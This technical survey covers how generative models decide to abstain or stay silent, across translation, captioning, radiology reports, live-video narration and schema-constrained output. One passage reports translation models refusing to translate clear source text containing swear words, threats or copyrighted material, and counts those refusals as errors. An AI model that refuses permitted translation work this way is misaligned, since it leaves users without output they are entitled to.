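This method scored 63.9 on BLEURT, a learned measure of quality, compared with 59.9 for a beam search that only forbids stopping before the required length, whose output often broke off mid-sentence. The method isn't ready for ordinary use, because the researchers took the required length from a human translation. They also applied it to LLaMA-7B with a classifier for good, non-empty responses, and human raters preferred its output to that of ordinary beam search by 55.0% to 30.5%.

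Excluding empty outputs from the search is only a partial solution for a translator that should sometimes abstain. The search can then never return an empty output, so the program needs a separate test to decide first whether the source contains a message.

### Which probability to use as a warning

Whether the empty string is more probable than the translation that beam search found depends mostly on how long the translation is and how many other ways there are to word it. Abstaining whenever the empty string is more probable would have withheld at least 51.8% of the translations on Stahlberg and Byrne's test set, including nearly all of those for long sentences.

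The probability of the empty string on its own is more informative. Yoshida and colleagues found that MarianMT gave the empty string a lower probability for longer sources, even though it was more often the most probable output for them, because the probability of the full translation fell faster. A fixed limit on the empty string's probability would therefore be more likely to reject short sentences than long ones.

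The abstain margin avoids the length problem differently, by comparing the end token only with the best first word. Borodin and colleagues tested it on four kinds of message-free source: empty strings, spaces, punctuation such as "!!!", and random characters. It separated these from real sentences with an AUROC of 0.999 for NLLB-200, a translator that covers about 200 languages, and 0.911 for MarianMT. But the average margin was below zero even for the message-free sources, so both models tended to write something. The opening puzzle arises because the end token can be less probable than the best first word and still more probable than a full translation, whose probability is the product of 20 or 60 probabilities.

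The two models arrive at that result differently. The researchers read a provisional choice from each layer of the decoder. In MarianMT, the end token was the leading choice in the middle layers for every kind of source, but the last layer reversed this. In NLLB-200, it was never the leading choice on average.

### Raising the end-of-sentence score

Adding a constant to the end token's score works for translation models much as it does for Whisper. By adding 6, Borodin and colleagues reduced the fabrication rate of NLLB-200 from 27.5% to 1.0% and that of MarianMT from 7.0% to 0.0%. They counted a copied string of random letters as a fabrication, although a human translator might well copy it too.

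The next table shows the loss in translation quality on real sentences from WMT19. COMET is a learned quality score, multiplied by 100 here, and length is presumably relative to the human translation.

| Model | Bias | COMET | BLEU | Length | Non-empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, English–Russian | 0 | 83.4 | 29.0 | 91% | 100% |
| | 6 | 80.9 | 25.2 | 82% | 100% |
| | 8 | 70.3 | 13.9 | 54% | 100% |
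| MarianMT, English–German | 0 | 79.9 | 37.7 | 97% | 100% |
| | 6 | 75.6 | 34.5 | 87% | 100% |
| | 10 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 8% | 87% |

At a bias of 6, translations of real sentences are about a tenth shorter. False silence doesn't measure this damage, because every real sentence still gets a translation. An instruction such as "Take one tablet daily unless you are pregnant" might lose everything after "daily" and still read as a complete sentence. A reader who doesn't know the source language couldn't tell that anything was missing, so a shortened translation is more dangerous than an empty one.

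The same figures suggest that applying the bias only to the first token would leave real translations almost unchanged. If no real translation became empty at a bias of 6, the end token wasn't winning at the first position, so the harm must come from later positions. The study doesn't report this test, and the first-position margins give a reason for caution. They should also have predicted the bias at which missed and false abstentions balance, as they roughly did for speech. But they predicted 3.5 for NLLB-200, where the measured value was 6, and 9.5 for MarianMT, where it was 3.

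No single setting suits every language. The researchers found no bias that kept at least 90% of real translations non-empty for Chinese with NLLB-200 or for Spanish with MarianMT.

Three of the four kinds of source can be rejected without a model. A few lines of code can check whether the text contains any letters and return it unchanged if it doesn't. The bias is worth its drawbacks only for sources that would pass this check, such as random letters.

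### Releasing translations by quality score

Most bad translations come from sources that have a message, and the end token is little help with these. A quality estimation model scores a translation against its source, and the system can withhold any that score below a threshold.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, tested how well such scores pick out segments with errors. They used 1,177 Chinese–English and 460 English–German segments from a 2023 evaluation in which human annotators marked the errors. AUC is another name for AUROC. Each half of the table lists the translation systems from best to worst.

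| Scorer, Chinese–English | Lan-BridgeMT | ONLINE-A | ANVITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| CometKiwi | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| prismSrc | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

| Scorer, English–German | GPT4-5shot | Lan-BridgeMT | AIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| CometKiwi | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| prismSrc | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The two stronger scorers for each language pair reached between 0.66 and 0.83, which is useful but well short of the near-perfect separation of speech from noise achieved with null tokens. A translation error can be one wrong word in a fluent sentence.

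All the scorers did worst on the best translation system, probably because its remaining errors are subtler. Replacing the translator with a better one may therefore make the gate less reliable. The systems in the test date from 2023, so scorers from that time would probably do even worse on current translators, though newer scorers may have improved enough to offset some of this.

The AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. On ANVITA's output, prismSrc had a lower AUC than CometKiwi but was better at picking out segments with no errors, while CometKiwi was better at finding the worst segments. A publisher that wants to release only a small, safe share of its translations should therefore compare scorers on their highest-scored segments.

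### From a tolerated error rate to a share for review

A translation agency will usually know how many errors it can accept, but not which score corresponds to that number. Garland and Berger give a procedure for working it out. The agency takes a sample of translations that people have checked, sorts it from worst score to best, and counts the errors that would remain if reviewers corrected everything up to a given score. Their example has ten segments:

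| Score | 25 | 75 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Suppose the agency tolerates one uncorrected segment in ten. If reviewers read only the segments that score 95 or less, they would miss three with errors, so the threshold has to rise to 99, which leaves one. Reviewers then have to read eight of the ten segments. To catch every error, they would have to read all ten, because one segment with a perfect score contains an error.

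The result is poor because this example's scores are no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.48. A larger invented example better shows what the tested scorers could do. Suppose 200 of 1,000 segments contain errors and the agency tolerates 40 uncorrected ones, so the threshold must catch the other 160. If the scores of good and bad segments follow bell curves of equal width, a scorer with an AUC of 0.83 also flags about 245 good segments, so reviewers read about 405. With an AUC of 0.66, they read about 640.

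The tolerated rate applies when people correct the segments that the gate holds back. If the system withholds those segments instead, the same 40 errors make up a larger share of what the reader sees. With the better scorer, coverage is about 60% and selective risk about 7%. With the weaker one, coverage is 36% and selective risk 11%. If the system released everything, the risk would be 20%. In the ten-segment example, the reader would see two translations, one of them wrong.

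An agency with no fixed target can choose the threshold by cost. Garland and Berger take a case where a missed error costs ten times as much as an unnecessary review, and there are five good segments for each bad one. They plot the share of errors caught against the share of good segments flagged, and look for the point where the slope of the curve falls to

(1 ÷ 10) ÷ (1 ÷ 5) = 0.5

For example, with 500 good segments and 100 bad ones, flagging another 1% of the good segments adds five unnecessary reviews. If that also catches another 0.5% of the bad ones, it prevents half an error on average, which is worth the cost of five reviews, so the agency breaks even. It loses money on extra reviews once they catch fewer bad segments than that.

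The sample has to resemble the real work in language pair, subject and translation system. Garland and Berger suggest a rough minimum of 50 segments with errors and 50 without. They also note that the calculation gives all errors equal weight, so a wrong dose counts the same as a clumsy phrase unless the agency weights errors by severity.

### Passing doubtful translations to a larger model

The reviewer can also be another model. In *Translate Smart, not Hard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) translated whole batches with a 7-billion-parameter model, scored the results with CometKiwi, and sent the lowest-scoring share to a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model did better overall but beat the smaller one on only 43% of texts, so using it for everything would waste much of the computation.

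Across 11 language pairs, the combination matched the larger model on an automatic measure while sending it 50% to 60% of the texts. People also rated translations of 500 texts for English–Spanish and English–Japanese. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference from the larger model once the combination sent it 30% to 50% of the texts, although a small difference could still exist.

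If compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, running the small model and a scorer of 0.5 billion parameters on every text takes 7.5 ÷ 70, or about 11%, of the compute needed to run the large model on everything. Sending half the texts on to the large model brings the total to 61%. The combination saves compute as long as less than about 89% of the texts are sent on.

Farinhas and colleagues also tried using the small model's own average log-probability to choose which translations to send to a bigger model, and this did little better than choosing at random. So although the end token's score helps indicate whether there is anything to translate, the model's confidence in its words is a poor guide to whether a bigger model would improve them.

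Their system sends a fixed share of each batch to the larger model instead of using a fixed threshold. This keeps use of the larger model predictable, but the system sends that share even when every translation is good, and no more when most are bad. It also never abstains. A meaningless source would probably score badly and go to the larger model, which would also translate it. To get an empty output, a developer would need to add a threshold after the larger model.

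### Repairing hallucinations instead of withholding them

If the source contains a message, a correct translation is better than none. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, retrained ALMA-7B-R, a language model specialised in translation, to avoid severely wrong translations. It had produced these for 0.127% of news sentences, or about one in 800, across five language pairs.

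A gate is a poor tool for failures this rare. In 100,000 sentences, a gate that caught every hallucination but wrongly withheld 5% of sound translations would block 127 hallucinations and nearly 5,000 good translations.

The researchers built their training data without human labels:

1. They translated between 2 and 10 million English sentences into each language with ALMA-7B-R.
2. A quality estimation model, BLASER 2.0-QE, flagged translations whose meaning was far from the source. Native speakers confirmed serious errors in 97% of a Chinese set of flagged translations and 87% of a German one.
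3. For each flagged sentence, the program sampled 40 new translations from the same model and kept the one closest in meaning to the source, according to a similarity model called LaBSE.
4. If the new translation passed the BLASER check, the two versions became a training pair.

Step 3 is itself a repair method, and it fixed 99.6% of the flagged translations. Switching to a different translator, NLLB-3.3B, fixed 96.5%, even though that model hallucinated about 14 times as often overall. A weaker model can fix a stronger one's failures because the two seldom fail on the same sentences. Even with the same model, very few sentences that failed in one language also failed in another.

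The retraining used preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one output over another. The loss has two parts:

loss = −ln σ(β ln [P(good) ÷ P(bad)]) − ln P(good)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. The first part widens the gap between the repaired translation and the hallucinated one, and the second makes the repaired translation more probable in absolute terms. The researchers also gave more weight to pairs that differed more in quality.

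| Version | Hallucination rate | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA-7B-R | 0.127% | 81.8 |
| Retrained on the hallucination pairs | 0.005% | 80.8 |
| Retrained on those and general quality pairs | 0.005% | 81.6 |
| ALMA-7B-R with repair after each detected failure | 0.002% | – |

That is a 96% reduction with almost no loss in quality, and it needs no detector once the model is in use. For French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data, the rate fell by 89%, from 0.273% to 0.030%.

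Both parts of the loss mattered. With the second alone, the hallucination rate fell only to 0.078%. With the first alone, it rose to 3.556%, but nearly all of the hallucinations were in Russian, where the count went from 186 to 83,836 in about half a million sentences. The other four languages improved. The first part depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so training can lower it while making both translations less likely, as may have happened in Russian.

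The 96% reduction depends partly on the detector, because Tang and colleagues used BLASER both to choose the training pairs and to count the remaining failures. A separate check for repeated phrases also showed an improvement. With a looser definition that included milder errors, the reduction was about 75%.

This training doesn't teach a model to abstain. Every source is a real sentence and every preferred output is a translation, so we can't tell from the results what the model does with a blank page. A model that has only learnt to replace bad text with better text might even be less likely to stop at the first token. The check for whether there is a message to translate should therefore be a separate step before repair.

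### How language models overgenerate

Older translation models tended to fail in obvious ways, repeating words dozens of times or producing fluent text unrelated to the source. Language models still do this. Between 58% and 86% of ALMA-7B-R's hallucinations, depending on the language, were repetitive loops. But language models also add kinds of text that older systems rarely produced.

Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, studied these additions at the translation company Language Weaver. They noticed the problem when their own quality estimation models rated translations as good that human translators had marked down for added content. They sort the additions into four types:

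- loops of repeated words or symbols
- text that is almost entirely unrelated to the source
- correct translations with an extra chunk, such as "Certainly!" or "Translation into Italian:"
- nearly correct translations with a few plausible extra words

The second type includes refusals. One model, asked to translate a sentence containing a swear word, apologised and offered to translate a politer version. Others refused to translate threats or copyrighted text. When the source was "1/3", a model said that a fraction needs no translation, then offered a Japanese version.

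A refusal is a kind of abstention, but it appears in the translation field with nothing to mark it as a refusal. The source text was also clear, so even a marked refusal would be an error, because the model should have translated the text.

The fourth type is the hardest to detect. A source sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation named the country as North Korea. The guess may have been right, but the source didn't name a country, and adding one could matter in a diplomatic text.

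Vasileva and Sim compared two detectors of added text in translations. One is a quality estimation model further trained on artificial examples of such additions. The other matches each word of the translation to words in the source and raises an alarm if two or more words in a row have no match. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of additions found.

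| Test set | Quality model: precision | Quality model: recall | Word matching: precision | Word matching: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test set, mostly refusals and explanations | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| English–Italian, a few extra words | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

The quality model and word matching both did well on refusals and explanations. The quality model missed most small additions. Word matching found 17 of the 22, and the five it missed were single words, but it also raised 59 false alarms on the other 175 segments. LaBSE, the similarity model that Tang and colleagues used to choose repairs, was also inadequate for small additions, because a sentence with one extra detail still means nearly the same as its source.

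A good translation sometimes adds words that a foreign reader needs. A translator may write out "NSW" as "New South Wales", or add the Italian word for "shop" when translating "Al's was around the corner". Only three of the 59 false alarms were clearly of this kind. Many of the others came from faulty matching, for instance where Italian needs several words for the English "get". The test had only 22 additions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but withholding every flagged segment would have removed more than three sound translations for each one with invented words.

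## Captioning: withholding text that does not fit the image

A program can match a translation to its source word by word, but a photograph has no words to match. Checking a caption therefore requires another measure of how well the sentence fits the picture. The probability that the captioning model gave to its own sentence is a poor measure of this.

### Why the model's own probability misleads

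An image can have many correct captions, which split the probability between them, just as good translations do. Suppose a photograph clearly shows a brown terrier asleep on a red sofa, and the model puts 60% of its probability on accurate captions. If there are twenty of these, all equally likely, each gets 3%. For a blurred photograph of a tin, the same model might put 15% on "a close up of an object on a table". A threshold of 10% would withhold the accurate caption and release the vague one. Averaging the log-probabilities over the words doesn't solve this, because stock phrases also get high averages, as they do with Whisper.

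Srinivasan and colleagues describe the same splitting in models that answer questions about images. They got better-calibrated confidence from two BLIP models by asking each model whether its answer was correct and using the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. For a third model, LLaVA-1.5, the average token probability worked best.

Choosing from a set list of answers should reduce the splitting, but probabilities can still be a poor guide when few errors are acceptable. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) tested models that answered over 70% of questions correctly. When limited to a 1% error rate, the models could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions. In one case, that share rose from 6.8% to 15.6% with the addition of a small network trained to predict from the image, question and answer whether the answer was right. This needs training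 data and access to the model's internal values, which a company that rents a captioner may not have.

### Scoring the caption with a second model

CLIP and SigLIP are models that turn both images and sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Their training pushes the embedding of an image towards that of its caption and away from those of other captions. A system can therefore embed an image and its proposed caption, calculate the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and withhold the caption if the result is too low:

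s = cos(image embedding, caption embedding)

Checking a caption against its image, like scoring the quality of a translation, needs no human reference. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that this works because a separate model with different encoders is unlikely to place a wrong caption close to the image.

They also point out that equivalent captions can get noticeably different scores, and that scores are distributed differently from one subject to another. When they compared frames from videos of 101 human actions with the correct labels, the similarity varied widely within some actions and little within others, so a single threshold can be too strict for one subject and too lenient for another.

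### Comparing with the captions of similar pictures

Sarkar and colleagues' remedy uses a large collection of images that already have captions. It requires no training and has four steps:

1. The scorer embeds the new image and finds the K image–caption pairs closest to it. K is 15 by default.
2. It averages the embeddings of those K captions, giving closer pairs more weight. If γᵢ is the similarity of pair i to the image and tᵢ is the embedding of its caption, the average is t̃ = Σ γᵢtᵢ ÷ Σ γᵢ.
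3. It compares the average with the embedding c of the proposed caption: s(c) = cos(t̃, c).
4. It makes altered versions of the caption by swapping the nouns, scores those too, and calculates the proposed caption's share:

score = exp(s(c) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(s(c′) ÷ τ)

The sum has to include the proposed caption as well as the altered ones, or the score could exceed 1. The constant τ sets how sharply the score responds to small differences.

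Suppose a photograph shows a girl walking a dog, and three retrieved pairs have similarities of 0.32, 0.28 and 0.20. Their captions get weights of 40%, 35% and 25%. The captioner has wrongly written "a girl walking a cat". A second photograph shows a ferry, and its caption is right. With τ at 0.05, invented similarities might give:

| Proposed caption | Its similarity | Similarities of two altered captions | Final score |
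|---|---|---|---|
| "a girl walking a cat" (wrong) | 0.62 | 0.70 (dog), 0.58 (rabbit) | 0.16 |
| "a ferry in a harbour" (right) | 0.55 | 0.43 (lorry), 0.41 (piano) | 0.87 |

The wrong caption scores higher than the right one on similarity, so no similarity threshold could keep the ferry caption and reject the cat caption. The last step reverses their order because "dog" fits the first picture better than "cat" does, while no other word fits the second better than "ferry".

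### How much the memory helps

To calculate selective risk, Sarkar and colleagues count a caption as an error if its CIDEr score is below 0.6. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, giving extra weight to rarer phrases. The loss formula printed in the paper reverses this and would count the good captions as errors, but the results make sense only if low-scoring captions are the errors.

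The table gives the AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better) on two collections of everyday photographs. "Plain" is the simple cosine similarity computed with a large SigLIP model.

| Captioner | MS-COCO, plain | MS-COCO, with memory | Flickr30K, plain | Flickr30K, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.136 | 0.109 | 0.229 | 0.219 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.119 | 0.089 |
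| Qwen-2.5-VL | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.106 | 0.092 |

In each row, both scorers rate the same captions, so the improvement comes entirely from better ranking. On MS-COCO, the improvement is 20% for BLIP-2 and 35% for Qwen-2.5-VL. Differences between rows also reflect how often each captioner is wrong.

BLIP-2 generated the reference captions, so a mistake it often makes could appear on both sides of the comparison and look like agreement. But the gain was larger for Qwen-2.5-VL, so these repeated mistakes can't account for all of the gain.

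The method also did slightly better on BLIP-2's captions than a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model asked to judge them, which had an AURC of 0.115. It takes about 17.5 milliseconds per caption when simple rules swap the nouns, compared with 14.1 for the plain cosine. Using a small language model for the swaps takes 57.9 milliseconds and lowers the AURC only from 0.113 to 0.109.

An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method, gave these results for BLIP-2 on MS-COCO:

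| Averaging retrieved captions | Comparing with altered captions | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.160 |
| yes | no | 0.143 |
| no | yes | 0.156 |
| yes | yes | 0.109 |

The first row should match the plain cosine score of 0.136 in the earlier table, but it doesn't, and the paper doesn't explain why. If 0.136 is the right baseline, each part makes the ranking worse when used alone. The evidence for using both together is sound either way.

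Retrieval has to draw on several captions. With only the closest one, the AURC was 0.153, and it improved to 0.130 with five and 0.109 with fifteen. Searching with the proposed caption instead of the image gave a worse AURC of 0.162, because a wrong caption retrieves others that are wrong in the same way.

The choice of collection matters most for specialised images. Sarkar and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-VL caption two sets of chest X-rays:

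| Scorer | Reference collection | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | none | 0.264 | 0.272 |
| SigLIP | general photographs | 0.252 | 0.275 |
| SigLIP | mixed medical images | 0.136 | 0.132 |
| BioMedCLIP, a medical scorer | none | 0.164 | 0.175 |
| BioMedCLIP | mixed medical images | 0.136 | 0.138 |

General photographs barely helped here, while medical ones halved the AURC with the same scorer. This result isn't evidence about hospitals' written reports, because each correct caption was "An image of" followed by a class label. The test therefore measures little more than whether the captioner named the right category.

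### Looking again before abstaining

A low score doesn't always mean the output is wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues' method, ReCoVERR, tries to recover good answers that a threshold would discard. Their example is a question about how many colours a tiled floor has. The model answers "two" with low confidence, but when asked which colours they are, it answers "red and white" with high confidence, which supports the first answer.

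ReCoVERR automates this. It first gathers descriptions of the image from an object detector and a second captioner. A language model then proposes follow-up questions, and the original model answers them. The system keeps a follow-up answer only if the model is confident in it and it affects how likely the original answer is. It then releases the original answer if the remaining evidence supports it strongly enough, and otherwise abstains.

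With an error limit of 20%, this raised the coverage of a calibrated BLIP2 from 21.9% to 36.7% of questions, while selective risk, the share of released answers that were wrong, rose from 11.9% to 16.1%. Most of the gain in coverage came from the initial descriptions, which raised it to 33.6% before any follow-up questions. With a limit of 10%, coverage rose from 3.4% to 23.6%, but 14.0% of the released answers were wrong. Every version tested exceeded the 10% limit, so the method is unsuitable where that limit must be met.

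ReCoVERR also seems to suit questions better than captions. When Sarkar and colleagues applied it to BLIP-2's captions on MS-COCO, its AURC was 0.142, slightly worse than the 0.136 from plain cosine similarity.

### Withholding one sentence of a report

A long description can contain one invented sentence among several true ones, and withholding all of it wastes the true ones. Radiology reports are a good test because each sentence usually makes a separate claim. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024), in *RadFlag*, flag individual sentences by checking whether a model repeats them:

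1. The model writes one report on a chest X-ray with little randomness, then ten more with greater randomness.
2. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence of the first report.
3. The program flags a sentence if the count is below a threshold, which was 6 for a model called MedVersa.

Counting claims avoids the problem with caption probabilities, because ten reports can word the same finding differently and still agree. Zhang and colleagues also tried scores based on token probabilities, but these failed to identify the invented claims.

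GPT-4 then judged the sentences against reports written by radiologists, with these results for MedVersa:

| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the radiologist's report | 54 | 852 |
| Not supported | 147 | 375 |

About 73% of the flags were correct, but the method found only 28% of the unsupported sentences. Deleting everything it flagged would remove 6% of the true sentences and lower the unsupported share of the text from 37% to 31%. With a stricter threshold, 82% of the flags were correct, but the method found only 16% of the unsupported sentences.

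The method can find only claims on which the model is inconsistent. It did better on devices such as tubes and pacemakers, where 54 of 63 flags were correct, than on the lungs, where 24 of 39 were. When comparing the ten reports, it treats a small disagreement, such as "mild" instead of "moderate", as support, but the final judgement counts the same disagreement as an error. The method will therefore often miss mistakes of degree.

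The figures are less certain because both stages used GPT-4, so a misreading could affect both the flag and the verdict. GPT-4's verdicts matched those of clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences.

Deleting a sentence from a radiology report can also change the meaning of the rest. Radiologists often don't mention normal findings, so if the program deletes a true sentence about fluid around the lung, a doctor may conclude that there is none. Marking the sentence for review is safer than deleting it.

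The alternative is to withhold whole reports. Zhang and colleagues set aside the 57 of 208 reports with at least two flagged sentences. These averaged 4.2 unsupported sentences each, compared with 1.9 in the rest. Withholding whole reports removes more unsupported text than deleting single sentences, but a radiologist then has to write over a quarter of the reports from scratch.

### Photographs that nobody can describe

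Some images show nothing a caption could describe. Blind people can't check a photograph before sending it, and some of the photographs they take are almost entirely black or white. In *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) collected five captions for each of 39,181 photographs taken by blind people. Workers who could not make out the content pressed a button that entered the fixed sentence "Quality issues are too severe to recognize visual content."

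| Workers out of five who pressed the button | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs | 68.5% | 16.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.2% |

This collection, VizWiz-Captions, therefore contains thousands of examples of correct refusals, which most training data lacks. But Gurari and colleagues removed the fixed sentence before training and testing their captioners, to focus the work on generating new captions. The models therefore had no examples of declining to learn from, and they captioned the difficult photographs badly. One model's CIDEr score was 65.8 on photographs that all five workers could describe and 42.7 on photographs that three or four of them could not.

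In *Eliminating the Quality Paradox in VizWiz Captioning via Data-Centric Curation*, Dhiputra and Baita (2026) trained a BLIP model only on captions that their program classified as good. They report that it captions blurred and sharp photographs equally well. However, they also removed about 14% of the test photographs, partly for poor quality, so the result doesn't cover the photographs a model should decline to caption.

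Leaving the fixed sentence in the training data could make a captioner decline too often, much as translation models favour the empty string. If one worker in five pressed the button, the fixed sentence might get a probability of 20%, more than any single caption. A search for the most probable caption would then return the fixed sentence for a photograph that four workers in five could describe. Keeping the sentence only for the roughly 9% of photographs where most workers chose it would reduce this risk.

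Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, trained a separate classifier to decide whether a photograph is good enough to caption. *Feedback is Needed for Retakes* (2022) describes a similar filter that also estimates what is wrong, such as blur, darkness or bad framing, so that the user can try again. The filter withheld 610 of 3,875 test photographs (16%), and caption scores rose on the rest. However, removing any set of hard images would raise the scores, and they don't measure how many of the 610 had usable captions.

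Whether to withhold a caption at all is partly up to the users. Gurari and colleagues cite research in which many blind people preferred an inaccurate description to none. Whitehead and colleagues favour abstaining because these users often have no way to check an answer. A wrong guess about a medicine could do far more harm than one about a cushion, and *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites a check of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages, of which only 46% were legible. When a photograph is too dark, saying so and offering a doubtful caption with a warning may serve people better than silence or a confident guess.

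A program can check an image's pixels and reject a completely blank image before it reaches the model. Dhiputra and Baita's program penalised photographs with an average brightness of 15 or less, or 245 or more, on a scale from 0 to 255. The same rule would be dangerous for scanned documents, because a white page with black ink on 1% of its surface has an average brightness of about 252. The rule would therefore reject a page that held only a short note and a signature. Checking for any connected dark marks would be safer, though dust and scanner shadows would sometimes let a blank page through.

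### Choosing silence in live video

A model that narrates live video or watches for an event has to decide every second or so whether to say anything, and usually it shouldn't. Developers give it a null token that it can choose at each step instead of speaking. *FlowNar* (2026) describes a narrator that speaks when the probability of a "skip" token falls below a threshold. The program lowers the threshold for a short time after each remark, so the skip probability has to fall further before the narrator speaks again.

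The problem in training such a model is the opposite of Whisper's, because the data contain too much silence. In *Beyond Answering* (2026), the average training clip has between 24 and 42 silent steps, depending on the stage of training. If a clip has 24 silent steps and calls for one remark, a model that never speaks is right 96% of the time. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) reports that when every step counts equally, the model "simply learns to stay silent".

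Developers correct this by changing how much each decision counts:

- *MOSS-VL* gives silence and speech equal total weight, then reduces the weight of decisions that the model already gets right with confidence. The usual formula for the second adjustment is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct choice. An easy silence with p = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.0025, and a hard one with p = 0.4 gets 0.36.
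- *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild* (2026) keeps full weight on the first silence after a remark, reduces it for the silences that follow, and increases it for the start of a response.
- *Proactive Assistant Dialogue Generation from Streaming Egocentric Videos* (2025) trains on all the moments that need speech but only a random sample of the silent ones, and draws a new sample on each pass through the data.

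These corrections can go too far, and current systems mostly talk too much. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, tested video assistants on 1,060 tasks, such as reporting when water boils. Timing accuracy gives full credit for a prompt reply and none for one that is five seconds late. The silence score falls with each unnecessary reply:

silence score = 100 × (1 − unnecessary replies ÷ events to report)

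The score can't go below zero, so an assistant that makes one needless remark per event gets zero. The first two models in the table had to decide every second whether to speak, while the other two control their own timing.

| System | Timing accuracy | Silence score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV2 | 81.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.8 | 10.9 |
| JoyAI-VL | 66.8 | 29.2 |
| OneStreamer-4B | 57.2 | 37.9 |

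Human volunteers had a silence score of 74.7. In 69 of the videos, the requested event never happened, but JoyAI-VL still spoke in 89.9% of them, which is its fabrication rate for these videos. Qwen3-VL-8B spoke in only 5.8% when it could see the whole video before deciding, which a live assistant can't do.

Song and colleagues also ran Qwen3-VL-8B without any video. It responded in only 1.4% of the tasks where the event never happened, but it answered at least 77% of direct questions about the current view, with an accuracy of about 22%. Some of those answers may have been statements that it could see nothing, but the contrast still suggests that a direct question pushes a model to answer more than an instruction to wait does.

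Changing a threshold didn't solve the problem. In VideoLLM-online, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased timing accuracy from 30.2 to 51.7 but lowered the silence score from 56.4 to 18.4. Deleting replies at random had the opposite effect, raising the silence score and lowering timing accuracy. But when the researchers used the correct answers to delete only the unnecessary replies, the silence score reached 100 with no loss of timing accuracy. The systems were already producing the useful replies but failing to separate them from the unnecessary ones.

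Many of the unnecessary replies were repetitions. In a video with four green lights to report, Qwen3-VL-8B spoke 104 times, and 95 of those replies repeated something it had already said. It received a new prompt every second with no record of its earlier replies. Song and colleagues tried giving six models that record, which raised all six silence scores, though three of the models did worse overall. Giving a model tools and time to examine the video helped more. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 spoke about a quarter as often as the same model without tools and had roughly three times its silence score. But they took about half a minute per decision, which is far too slow when a decision is needed every second.

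## Structured output: fields that must be filled

Unlike a video assistant with nothing to report, a model that fills in forms usually can't stay silent, because the program that receives the form expects a value in every field. Developers mostly write these forms in JSON, a text format made of named fields. A schema lists the fields, gives each one a type, such as text or number, and marks which are required. A field can also be an enum, which accepts only values from a fixed list, such as "positive", "negative" and "mixed".

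### How a schema rules out a refusal

If a developer only describes the schema in the prompt, the model can still ignore it and reply in prose. Constrained decoding removes that option by blocking every token that would break the schema. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the procedure:

1. Software turns the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for what may follow any partial output.
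2. At each position, the grammar produces a mask that marks the legal tokens.
3. The model scores its whole vocabulary as usual, and the program removes every token that the mask doesn't allow.
4. The program picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the output and goes back to step 2, until it picks the end token.

The remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so the program divides each of them by their total. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula for a legal token:

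P′(token) = P(token) ÷ Z

Z is the total probability of all legal tokens before masking. Illegal tokens get zero.

Suppose a support ticket contains no message, the schema asks for the customer's mood, and each answer is a single token. The model puts 90% of its probability on words that begin a refusal in prose, such as "There is no message to assess". It puts 6% on "mixed", 2% on "positive" and 2% on "negative". The schema allows only the last three, so Z is 0.10. Dividing by Z raises "mixed" to 60% and the other two to 20% each. The program receives "mixed" with a probability of 60% and no record of the 90% that the model put on refusing.

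In a real form, the mask usually removes the refusal earlier, at the first token, because the form has to open with a brace. By the time the decoder reaches the mood field, it is continuing a partly completed form, and such text seldom switches to a refusal. The model may therefore appear confident at that field even before masking. A developer who runs an open model could record Z at the first token and treat a low value as a warning sign, although Z is also low when the model would have begun with "Here is the form".

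Adding an escape value to the enum helps only if the model has learnt to use it for declining, because the refusal's probability doesn't transfer to the new value. Suppose one of the 90 percentage points had been on "insufficient_evidence", and the schema now allows that value. The legal tokens add up to 11%, so when they are rescaled to 100%, the escape value gets 9% and "mixed" still gets 55%.

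Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't lower the chance of a correct answer if that answer is legal and the prompt stays the same. Over an answer of T tokens, its probability becomes

P′(correct answer) = P(correct answer) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

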